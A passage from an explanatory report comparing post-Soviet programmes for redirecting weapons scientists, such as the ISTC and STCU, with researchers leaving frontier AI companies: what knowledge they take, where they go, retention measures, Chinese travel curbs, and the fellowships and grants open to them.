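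GAO also proposed asking the Russian government to share the cost of future projects. If it paid part of the wages for civilian work, the donors would spend less and learn whether Russia valued the work. The Department of Energy neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

### Russia leaves

The argument over when to end the grants stopped when Russia withdrew. In July 2007, a senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO that IPP was no longer relevant because the economy was strong and Russian scientists were not a danger. The country's foreign debt had fallen from about 96 percent of national income in 1999 to about 5 percent. Five of the 14 American companies that GAO interviewed also thought the programme had outlived its purpose in Russia.

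On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw Russia from the ISTC, without giving an official reason. Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the centre's founding, told The Moscow Times that "the mission has been accomplished". Russia's prosperity is a plausible reason, and the newspaper reported that the government had come to find foreign aid embarrassing.

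Security probably mattered as well. Ryan said that the Russian security service had long feared that scientists would give away secrets on joint projects, and that the FBI had the same fear about American scientists. Congress also objected in 2008 when it learned that some institutes with American grants were working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr.

Fedchenko cites some experts who saw a return of the complaints about foreign influence over Russian security and research that had delayed the ISTC in 1993. They also pointed to the centre's practice of paying scientists directly, which took control of the money away from institute directors. If they are right, the direct payments that protected scientists' wages also reduced the directors' support for the centre.

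In April 2011 the ISTC still had 355 projects in Russia, worth about $155 million, and another $95 million of projects in other former Soviet republics. Its director, Adriaan van der Meer, was negotiating to close the Russian projects gradually over several years. The United States and the European Union each paid about a third of the cost, and Canada, Norway, Japan and South Korea paid the rest.

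The centre moved to Astana in July 2015, and its remaining members signed a new agreement that December. According to ISTC, the agreement allows the centre to work anywhere in the world and allows any country to join. It covers radioactive materials as well as nuclear, chemical and biological ones, and training as well as research. By 2018 the centre was active in the Middle East and Africa and had approved a programme for the nuclear industry in southern Africa.

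The new mandate makes graduation harder to define. Donors can stop supplementing a physicist's salary when his institute can pay him, but there is no similar point at which a region has had enough training in laboratory safety. On Weiner's argument, the mandate may have changed partly because an organisation that has lost its main task will look for others. But member governments also had good reason to want a wider remit, because people outside the former Soviet Union can misuse the same skills.

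### The war in Ukraine and the American withdrawal

President Trump's order of 7 January 2026 ended American support for the STCU without finding that Ukrainian institutes could manage alone. In the Federal Register text, he determined that membership of all 66 listed organisations was contrary to American interests and told departments to withdraw as soon as possible. He gave no separate reason for the STCU. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the organisations collectively as "anti-American, useless, or wasteful".

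The decision was abrupt. American representatives had attended the STCU board's meeting in Chisinau in September 2025, where the board approved $16.2 million for 2025, according to Euromaidan Press. It also approved a research programme led by the US National Science Foundation, with money from the US National Academy of Sciences and the Office of Naval Research. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* (2026) reported doubts about whether a president could leave such bodies without Congress.

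Like the ISTC, the STCU now does a good deal of work that has little to do with redirecting weapons scientists. Since the Russian invasion of 2022 it has worked with the European Union, the United States and scientific organisations to find and support opportunities for Ukrainian scientists displaced by the war, according to Euromaidan Press, which did not say how many people the centre had helped. The STCU also trains people in countries including Moldova, Armenia, Albania and North Macedonia to respond to chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies. The European Union paid for one such course in Azerbaijan in September 2025.

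The war also led to political accusations about dual-use research. In 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry accused the STCU of distributing grants for Pentagon research on biological weapons. Western governments and the STCU rejected the claim, and the STCU's board unanimously condemned it. A body that pays former weapons scientists to do biology is vulnerable to such accusations, even false ones, because outsiders cannot easily tell defensive research from offensive research.

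The European Union is now the STCU's main source of money. Militarnyi's *USA stopped co-financing Ukrainian Science and Technology Center* reported that American donors had long supplied a significant part of the budget, and that the American withdrawal ends both project funding and membership fees. Two senior Western officials, speaking anonymously, told Kyiv Post that the withdrawal was a tangible risk (*Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog*).

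The risk depends on what other work the Ukrainian scientists can find. Some have lost their homes and laboratories, so their position resembles that of Russian scientists in 1992. But Ukraine is at war and needs engineers who understand missiles and explosives, so many of them probably have better prospects at home than the Miass engineers had. The objection that grants subsidise weapons institutes is also weaker here, because Western governments that are arming Ukraine have little reason to mind if a grant helps keep a missile team together. They would still mind if it preserved skills in nuclear or biological weapons.

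Some American money still reaches Ukrainian science. The National Academies' *Science and Innovation Fund for Ukraine Partners with Ukrainian Catholic University*, last updated in August 2026, announces a new centre for formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software works as intended. The centre may well help to keep computer scientists in Ukraine, but it is not intended for people who know how to make weapons.

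The ISTC was not on Trump's list and was still inviting proposals for joint research with Japan in 2026. But its position is not entirely secure, because Trump wrote in the January order that he was still reviewing further findings from the Secretary of State.

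## What do departing AI researchers know, and where do they go?

Researchers who leave frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, seldom face poverty. Most of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined one of three competitors: Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. These companies want the researchers' skills for ordinary commercial reasons, whereas Soviet warhead designers had few lawful buyers for theirs. But some of what AI researchers know could help someone do harm, so it matters what they take with them and who hires them.

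### What leaves with a person

Departing researchers know, among other things, how their company trains its models. A company first trains a model on a vast collection of text and other data, then uses worked examples and rewards to make it useful. Its researchers know which data, settings and order of stages gave good results. Much of this would fit in a document, and a researcher could explain the main points in conversation.

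*AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) reports that the most sought-after people offer more than anyone could learn from papers or code, including judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. David Luan, who had led research at OpenAI and then ran an Amazon AI laboratory, said in an interview that this experience is hard to replace because a training team produces a single model, so a choice at one stage can upset the others in ways that nobody predicted (Heath, 2025, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*). Engineers building a word processor, by contrast, can divide it into parts and work on them separately. Luan thought newcomers could contribute very quickly, but wanted them to work beside a few people who had learned from earlier training runs.

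This knowledge is tacit, and some of it is shared within teams, like the communal knowledge Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in weapons programmes. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* reports that the leading companies closely guard even how they organise their training teams.

Researchers may also know about security and safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to catch some of what gets through. The people who build these defences know what the filters look for and which tricks have worked against them. Security staff know how the company guards a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it. Staff also use models months ahead of anything the public can see (Frazier and Chandar, 2026, *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*), so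 people who leave have some idea of what is coming.

How dangerous each kind of knowledge is depends on what else a buyer needs to use it. Someone who knows how to train a frontier model can't do it without thousands of specialised chips, just as a bomb designer can't do much without plutonium. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But companies with few chips try to use them more efficiently, and skilled recruits can help. Someone who knows how to get past a safeguard needs almost no equipment to do it, which makes this knowledge more like knowledge of biological weapons. It becomes much less valuable, though, if the company fixes the weakness after the employee leaves.

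### How many people matter?

Luan told Heath that he would trust probably fewer than 150 people in the world with a giant computing budget to plan and train a frontier model. He thought perhaps 500 more would be extremely valuable on a team that already had enough of these leaders. In 2024 The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta* had put the number of star researchers who could build cutting-edge models at "perhaps several hundred".

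*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, concerns a much larger group. It would restrict research that brings superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks) closer or helps developers evade checks on their chips. The paper estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

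A third count comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

| Who is counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who could lead the training of a frontier model | under 150 | Luan's judgement |
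| Other very valuable contributors | about 500 | Luan's judgement |
| People critical to frontier AI | hundreds | Scher and colleagues, citing Luan |
| Researchers at top AI companies | about 5,000 | Scher and colleagues, from lists of contributors |
| Research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies | 20,900 | Zeki Data, from public information |
| People attending top AI conferences | about 70,000 | Scher and colleagues |

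The estimates differ because they count different groups, much as early estimates of Soviet weapons experts ranged from 500 potential leaders to 60,000 people with practical experience. Luan was thinking of the people an employer would choose to run a very expensive project. Scher and colleagues were thinking of a ban, which would have to cover anyone who might find a way to train powerful models with far fewer chips, including people who had never led a large project. They therefore propose that governments monitor researchers' employment.

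None of these estimates is very reliable. Luan was answering an interviewer's question on the spot, and as the head of a laboratory he was competing for the people he called scarce. The "hundreds" in the MIRI report rests on his answer, so it is not an independent estimate. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' publications, then nearly doubled that to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not give enough detail. Zeki's figure is four times as large, partly because it includes applied scientists and machine-learning engineers.

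The critical group also changes quickly. Luan said some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. A list of critical AI researchers might therefore be badly out of date within a few years, whereas a donor in 1992 could treat the number of Soviet-trained weapons designers as fixed.

### Where they go

Zeki found that 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The other 40 percent went elsewhere, possibly to start-ups, universities or companies that do not train frontier models. These figures cover only DeepMind, and people who leave Anthropic or OpenAI may choose differently.

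Some departing researchers move in groups, which lets them take some of a team's shared knowledge with them. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed. According to Verdict, a business news site, about 20 former OpenAI employees joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

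Start-ups like hers are known as neolabs. Fortune (2026) describes them as a new generation of frontier companies, many started by veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by Radical Ventures, an investor in the field, lists more than 40 companies raising $40 billion over three years. The longer period explains some of the difference, and the definition of a neolab may explain more. Neither total shows how many people moved.

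Former employers sometimes back the companies that departing researchers start. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues. IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is backing Discovery Loop, so Alphabet has an interest in it even though the scientists have left.

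Many founders soon leave their start-ups. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), which cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI. The French start-up H Company lost three of its five co-founders. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, examined six neolabs and judged that three were on course to reach the frontier only in the mid to late 2030s. If that is right, some founders will spend years away from the most advanced work, and their knowledge of current methods will go out of date.

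Other departing researchers move into applied science without a donor paying them to. William Fedus, a former OpenAI researcher, leads Periodic Labs, which uses AI for science (Axios, *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, 2025). Miles Wang left OpenAI in July 2026 to work on drug discovery. According to *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026), he was in talks to raise $200 million for a company that had no name or product. The ISTC paid weapons scientists to make similar moves into civilian research, but these AI researchers were already doing civilian work.

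There is little evidence about researchers moving abroad. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were not competing for the same people as the leading American ones. But Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of bringing its own talent home in recent years (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). Neither source gives numbers, but they could both be right if most of the returning researchers came from universities or less prominent jobs.

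Some people go to government and non-profit bodies, a few of which offer funding that leavers can apply for, but there is no good count of these moves either. Paul Christiano's career shows how people can move among these sectors. He helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, became head of safety at an American government institute and now leads a non-profit research centre. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the non-profit behind OpenAI, according to *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI*, a report by the Israeli news site ynet.

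AI researchers who leave universities mostly go to companies. The Economist quoted Stanford University figures showing that in 2011 about 41 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry and roughly the same share into academia. By 2022, 71 percent went into industry and 20 percent into academia. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, finds that those who move to industry publish less and patent more. So the public learns less from their work, and their employers have more secrets to protect when those researchers leave.

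### Job changes and theft

Changing jobs is lawful, and none of these moves alone is evidence that anyone took a secret. The dispute closest to theft is Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. If Apple is right, some candidates gave away secrets before they changed jobs. The allegation is unproven, and the number of employees who moved is not evidence for it.

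Lawsuits are also likely to miss much of the knowledge that moves between companies. Investigators can look for training code that an engineer copied to a private account. But she may also save her new colleagues months of work by telling them that a promising idea is a dead end, and that conversation may leave no trace. Even she may find it hard to separate her former employer's secrets from her own experience.

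Commercial theft is also a poor measure of danger. When one American company learns another's training methods, the company that developed them may lose a lot of money with little effect on public safety, although a faster race between the two could create its own risks. A former employee who showed a criminal group how to get past a model's safeguards might cost the company almost nothing and do much more harm. Danilenko's work in Iran, if the suspicions about it are correct, was harmful because of what his employer wanted to build. Counting AI job changes or lawsuits does not measure that kind of harm.

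### How companies hold on to people

AI companies most often try to keep researchers by paying them partly in shares that they receive only if they stay until a set date. Leaving before then is expensive, but some people do it anyway. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares were due, and warned publicly about the dangers of the technology. Andrew Tulloch left Meta less than a year after it recruited him with a package that press reports put at $1.5 billion. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind ChatGPT, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, although Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team. Even very large sums can fail to keep people, but these cases don't show how often, because people who stay for their shares rarely make the news.

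Company averages add a little information. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, for employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. The second column is from Zeki.

| Company | Still employed two years after hiring | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
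| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic kept the largest proportion of its staff although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not match Meta's highest offers. This is limited evidence that people stay for the mission rather than the money. The value of Anthropic's shares may also have kept them there, and the SignalFire figures cover people hired before the largest pay offers of 2025. Meta might have lost even more people if it had paid less.

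Zeki's ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast a company grows as well as how well it keeps its staff. For example, if two companies with 1,000 researchers each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 1,500 people while the other hires 200, their ratios are 15 and 2, although both lost a tenth of their staff. Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27 percent, so their ratios would differ widely even if their staff were equally likely to leave.

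Researchers also told Axios that they care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to choose their technical approach. Some of these wishes conflict with secrecy. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a stricter review and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened one of its main attractions. The timing fits, but DeepMind was also moving people from open-ended science to commercial products, and rivals were offering more money, so the effect of the embargo alone is unclear.

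Companies can also try to delay a move. Fortune (2025) reported that they were using strict non-compete clauses as well as high pay. One variant is garden leave, in which an employee who resigns is paid not to join a competitor for a set period. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce non-compete clauses, so these measures probably matter more elsewhere, for example at DeepMind in London. There seems to be no published evidence on how well garden leave protects AI secrets. If DeepMind was right that delaying a paper by six months is useful, garden leave of the same length might protect similar facts. It would do much less to keep a researcher's judgement from a competitor, because judgement built up over years isn't lost in six months.

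Trade-secret suits come even later, normally after a company believes that information has leaked, so their main benefit is to make the next person more careful. Apple's case does not yet show whether that works.

### Travel limits in China

China has gone further by restricting the people themselves. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the authorities choose them partly by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. Beijing had long applied similar rules to nuclear scientists.

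The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September some of China's top AI talent also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel. This makes it harder for a family to emigrate one member at a time. New rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

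Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people these limits have stopped. The Russian experience suggests that they can keep people from leaving, since police halted the missile engineers from Miass at the airport. They do less to stop people from giving advice online. They may also backfire, because an ambitious young engineer who expects to need permission later has a reason to go abroad now, and companies may find it harder to recruit people who value their freedom to travel. The reports rely on unnamed sources and do not say whether either effect has happened.

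### Unpaid wages then, high offers now

Russian weapons scientists had strong reasons to leave in 1992. Their wages were months late, and North Korea offered the Miass engineers at least 30 times what a senior scientist in Russia earned. AI researchers are drawn away by attractive offers rather than pushed out by hardship. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) mentions a reported Meta offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years. At that rate, the $1.2 billion that the ISTC received up to 2017, for 76,000 scientists, would have paid one researcher for about 19 years.

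Few researchers get such an offer, but the pay gap between industry and academia is large below that level too. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* finds that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. A modest grant could improve a Russian physicist's life because his alternative was so poor. For most AI researchers, the same grant would mean a large pay cut, so it would appeal mainly to people who wanted to leave the industry for other reasons, as Coxon did.

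High pay also gives less cause for the fear that drove the first redirection programmes, because a researcher with several lawful offers has little financial reason to work for a criminal group or a hostile government. The remaining risk comes from people with other motives, such as ideology, resentment or loyalty to another country, and a pay rise is unlikely to change their minds.

Demand for AI researchers may not last. Some researchers told Axios they worry about losing bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models, and a financial adviser said that even clients with a lot of company stock often ask what happens if their good fortune ends. If companies stopped needing most of these people within a few years, many would still have substantial savings, but those who had joined too late to save much would be closer to the position of the Russian scientists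 in 1992.

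## What schemes exist for researchers who leave AI companies, and do they work?

As of 4 December 2026, no fund seems to exist specifically to help people who leave frontier AI companies find other work. Leavers can apply for general grants and fellowships in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, but they compete with students, academics and engineers from other industries. A few legal-aid funds serve AI-company insiders, but only those who speak out. There is little good evidence that any of these schemes changes where leavers go.

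New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), one of them described leaving in four steps: not wanting to take part, resigning, probably telling people, and then having no idea what to do next. A redirection scheme would offer people at that last step other work.

### Fellowships and grants

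In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and provides a stipend, computing power and OpenAI mentors. Each fellow must produce substantial work, such as a paper or a data set. *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship*, from crypto.news, gives the only available figure for the stipend, $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month in computing. The stipend would total about $81,000 over 21 weeks. OpenAI ranks research ability above formal credentials, so someone who had left a competitor could do well, but the announcement does not mention former frontier staff.

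Other companies have similar programmes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* reports that Anthropic pays independent researchers to work on safety and security, and that Google and DeepMind take students and fellows into their teams for several months.

Two fellowships outside the companies show the usual range of schemes. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the five-month Astra Fellowship, which helps people move into AI safety by providing full funding, a mentor and career support. The Pivotal fellowship in London lasts nine weeks and pays £6,000 to £8,000, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*. Pivotal has mostly helped researchers early in their careers, and a senior engineer from OpenAI would gain little from it.

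AI companies also fund research grants jointly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund of more than $10 million with several philanthropies in October 2023. At first, the money was for researchers affiliated with universities, research institutions or start-ups, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Anyone who had just resigned would have needed a new institution before receiving a grant. Team grants for Russian scientists had a similar limit, since they could not reach scientists who had left their institutes. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

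Governments offer both grants and jobs. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total and has made its first 60 grants. Those grants average at most £450,000, and some of the money is probably for later rounds. Former company researchers can also apply for ordinary jobs at the institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Paul Christiano, who had worked at a frontier company, became head of safety at the American institute.

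Philanthropy offers the widest choice of schemes. Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports people who want careers that reduce the risks from advanced AI or biological catastrophes. It accepts applications all year and tries to review them within six weeks. *Career Development and Transition Funding* describes the programme as open to people at any career stage, for purposes including graduate study, unpaid internships and independent study. That could cover a researcher who has left an AI company and needs six months to think. But the first example of a suitable applicant in Open Philanthropy's *Career Development and Transition Funding*, an earlier version of the scheme, was a final-year undergraduate who wanted a further degree in machine learning.

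EA Funds, a grant-making organisation in the effective altruism movement, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. The new fund mainly supports people and organisations starting something new, usually with less than $150,000. It began with about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of $150,000, and is trying to raise more.

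The closest scheme to a fund for researchers who leave AI companies is *The Bridge*, from BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety. It would give grants to people with a strong record who are ready to leave their careers and work on AI safety full-time, whether by joining an existing organisation, starting a project or spending a period learning. In March 2026 BlueDot was still designing the selection process and the grants.

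### Help for people who speak out

Researchers who leave AI companies and want to warn the public may need a lawyer sooner than a new job. *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers in AI companies, lists three bodies that give free legal advice and can pay some costs. The guide puts typical legal fees in a retaliation dispute at $20,000 to $200,000, and the loss of income at 7 to 10 percent a year.

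One of the three, LASST, specialises in AI safety. According to AIWI's *LASST*, it helps current and former employees with legal problems in the United States, without requiring proof that they are poor. It pays for lawyers, court fees and technical experts, but not for living expenses or a change of career. The other two, Psst.org and The Signals Network, work worldwide and can help with both, although The Signals Network pays living expenses only for a short time.

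Only researchers who make a disclosure can get this support. A researcher who leaves quietly cannot, even with the same knowledge and the same need for work. The organisations that provide it aim to make reporting wrongdoing safer, and any effect on where people with dangerous skills end up is a by-product.

The table compares the main schemes. A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Amount | Duration | Number funded | Seeks former frontier staff? |
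|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Researchers and engineers outside OpenAI | $3,850 a week, as reported | 5 months | — | Not specifically |
| Astra Fellowship | People entering AI safety | Full funding | 5 months | — | Not specifically |
| Pivotal fellowship | Mostly early-career researchers | £6,000–£8,000 | 9 weeks | — | No |
| AI Safety Fund | At first, researchers at institutions and start-ups | Over $10 million in all | — | Two rounds | Not specifically |
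| Alignment Project | Safety researchers worldwide | £27 million in all | — | 60 grants | Not specifically |
| Coefficient career funding | Individuals at any career stage | — | — | — | Not specifically |
| Transformative AI Fund | People and organisations starting something new | Usually under $150,000 | — | — | Not specifically |
| The Bridge | People with a strong record leaving another career | Undecided in March 2026 | Undecided | None by March 2026 | Would suit them |
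| LASST | AI insiders who speak out, and their supporters | Legal costs | Depends on the case | — | Yes |
| Psst.org, The Signals Network | Whistleblowers in technology and other fields | Legal, living and career costs | Depends on the case | — | Yes, if they speak out |

A redirection scheme has to reach people with rare skills, change what they would otherwise have done, and keep them in the new work. None of the schemes in the table was designed to do all three. Most exist to produce more safety research, which they can do without redirecting or retaining anyone with dangerous skills.

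### Do the schemes reach people with rare skills?

The fellowships and grants select people for their promise as safety researchers. The IPP programme asked Russian scientists whether they had worked on weapons, but a fellowship has less reason to ask what an applicant knows that could do harm. Its ideal candidate may be a brilliant graduate who has never worked at a frontier company.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is the kind of person a redirection programme would look for. He was a capabilities researcher, who worked to make models more powerful and more autonomous. According to Huxiu's summary, he had worked at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, so he had recent experience of two leading companies. If he moved to safety research, he would use his skills for a different purpose, as a warhead designer did when he worked on artificial legs.

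Alex Turner was already a safety researcher when he left Google DeepMind in 2026. NDTV Profit reports that he objected to the company's defence agreements, which in his view allowed the Pentagon to use its technology without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Paying him to do safety research elsewhere would support useful work but would not redirect him. He may still know things that someone could misuse, because safety researchers learn where a company's defences are weak.

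Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Nothing suggests that he would misuse what he knows. But knowledge of safeguards is easy to misuse, so a donor worried about that would want to keep in touch with people who have held such posts. None of the grant programmes is meant to do this.

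Sampura Research is the best example of philanthropic money reaching former staff of frontier AI companies. Rishub Jain, who worked on AlphaFold and then on safety at DeepMind, co-founded the non-profit, and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, plans to join. The founders have raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. They plan to build a "judge" that combines people and AI to catch unsafe behaviour in other AI systems, for example by asking a person when the automated part is unsure. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told NDTV Profit that such tests should be tailored to particular uses of AI, just as a drug is declared safe only for particular illnesses and doses.

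Private investors attract the few researchers who could lead the training of a frontier model more strongly than any of these schemes do. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within four months, as Singh notes. That is about a thousand times what the Transformative AI Fund started with. The company aims to build superintelligence safely, so its investors are paying him to do much the same work under a new owner. A $150,000 grant could attract such a person only if they had already decided against that work.

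There is some sign that other researchers do change direction. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals worth about $40 million in 2025, it encouraged people who had barely thought about the listed topics to apply, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do good work. It did not say there how many had switched or how many of them came from frontier companies. They could include academics who moved from fields such as computer vision and had never worked with a company's secrets.

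### Would they have changed jobs anyway?

Jain's grant clearly changed the size of his project, but probably not its direction. He and his colleagues at DeepMind found in 2024 that people and AI together were better at spotting vulnerabilities than AI alone. The advantage was modest, and some of the team lost interest. Jain continued the work in his free time and spent his own money on computing. He was already thinking of becoming an independent researcher before he left in May 2026.

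He first asked Coefficient Giving for a small sum to cover research expenses. Jake Mendel, who helps choose its technical AI safety grants, told NDTV Profit that the funder had encouraged him to return with a more ambitious proposal. He did, and received 18 months of funding. Without it, he might well have worked on the same problem alone, with a much smaller budget. The grant may be a very good use of a donor's money if the research succeeds, but it did not draw a scientist away from more dangerous work.

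Coxon had even less need of a grant when he left. He gave up his Anthropic shares but still had some in OpenAI, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. OpenAI's lawyers had more leverage over Daniel Kokotajlo, who left earlier. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million in shares he had already earned, 85 percent of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He left without a scheme to replace the money.

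Many staff at AI companies have savings. Those at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out $14 billion in shares, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The total doesn't show how evenly the money is spread, and someone who joined recently may have sold nothing. But people with several million dollars can pay for their own year off. They are more likely to lack colleagues, computing power or a sense of what to do next.

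These cases cannot show that a fund for leavers would be useless. Coxon and Kokotajlo left without one, but a researcher who wanted to leave and stayed to support a family would not appear in any list of departures. EA Funds similarly argues that a small, reliable grant at the start should persuade more people to become founders, because most weigh a secure job against months of uncertain fundraising. That is plausible for a graduate student or an engineer at a small company. It is less clear for someone earning a salary at a frontier AI company, because the grant replaces a smaller part of what they give up.

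To measure the effect, a funder would have to follow the applicants it rejected as well as those it paid. Some funders already have the names of those they rejected. The AI Safety Fund chose its latest recipients from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, so it must have rejected many applicants. Those who narrowly missed would make the best comparison group, like the scientists just below the threshold for a $500 grant in Ganguli's study of Russia.

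### Do they stay in the new work?

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* gives the most specific result: over 80 percent of the first group of fellows now work full-time in AI safety. This is encouraging, and more useful than a count of grants paid. But Constellation is reporting on its own programme, and it does not give the size of the group, the number of fellows who answered or a comparison with similar people who did not take part. The comparison matters because most people who apply for a five-month fellowship in AI safety already want a job in the field.

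A fellowship's success rate does not show how many people it has added to the field. In an invented example, 20 people complete a fellowship and 16 of them, or 80 percent, find work in the field. If none of them would have found such work otherwise, the fellowship has added 16 people, or one for every 1.25 places. But if 12 of 20 equally good applicants who were turned down also found such jobs, it has added only four, or one for every five places.

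Astra's former fellows work at non-profits and government institutes, but also at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a scheme that brings outsiders into AI safety can supply the same companies that other researchers are leaving. Some researchers who leave also return to the industry. William Saunders left OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public and testified to a US Senate committee. AIWI reports that he now works at Anthropic. Kokotajlo, who supported the same letter, runs a non-profit called the AI Futures Project.

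Whether Saunders's return to a frontier company counts as a failure depends on the donor's aim. A donor who wanted to slow the development of powerful models would be disappointed to see a grantee join Anthropic, even in a safety team. If the aim was to keep dangerous knowledge from criminals and hostile governments, a job at a company with its own security staff is one of the safer outcomes. The ISTC's donors faced a similar difficulty, since a Russian scientist who went back to his weapons institute had stayed in the country but had not left weapons work.

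One small programme, run by the AI Leadership Collective, tries to retain people rather than move them. Its fellowships help frontier-company employees carry out safety projects where they already work, according to *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*. This avoids having to find them new jobs, but does not help people who have stopped trusting their employer. Huxiu presents that loss of trust as what the eight people New York Magazine interviewed had in common.

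It is too early to judge the newer schemes. OpenAI's first fellows do not finish until February 2027, and evidence on whether they stay in the field will take longer. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, with figures on grants and an assessment of their results. Its managers expect most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. That approach is more suitable for funding research than for running a security programme, where one grantee who goes to the wrong employer may matter more than all the successes.

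The Long-Term Future Fund could provide better evidence, because it has made more than 820 grants since 2017. EA Funds says the fund gave many people and organisations their first funding, but data on where those people worked two or five years later would be more informative.

### How far does the money depend on AI companies?

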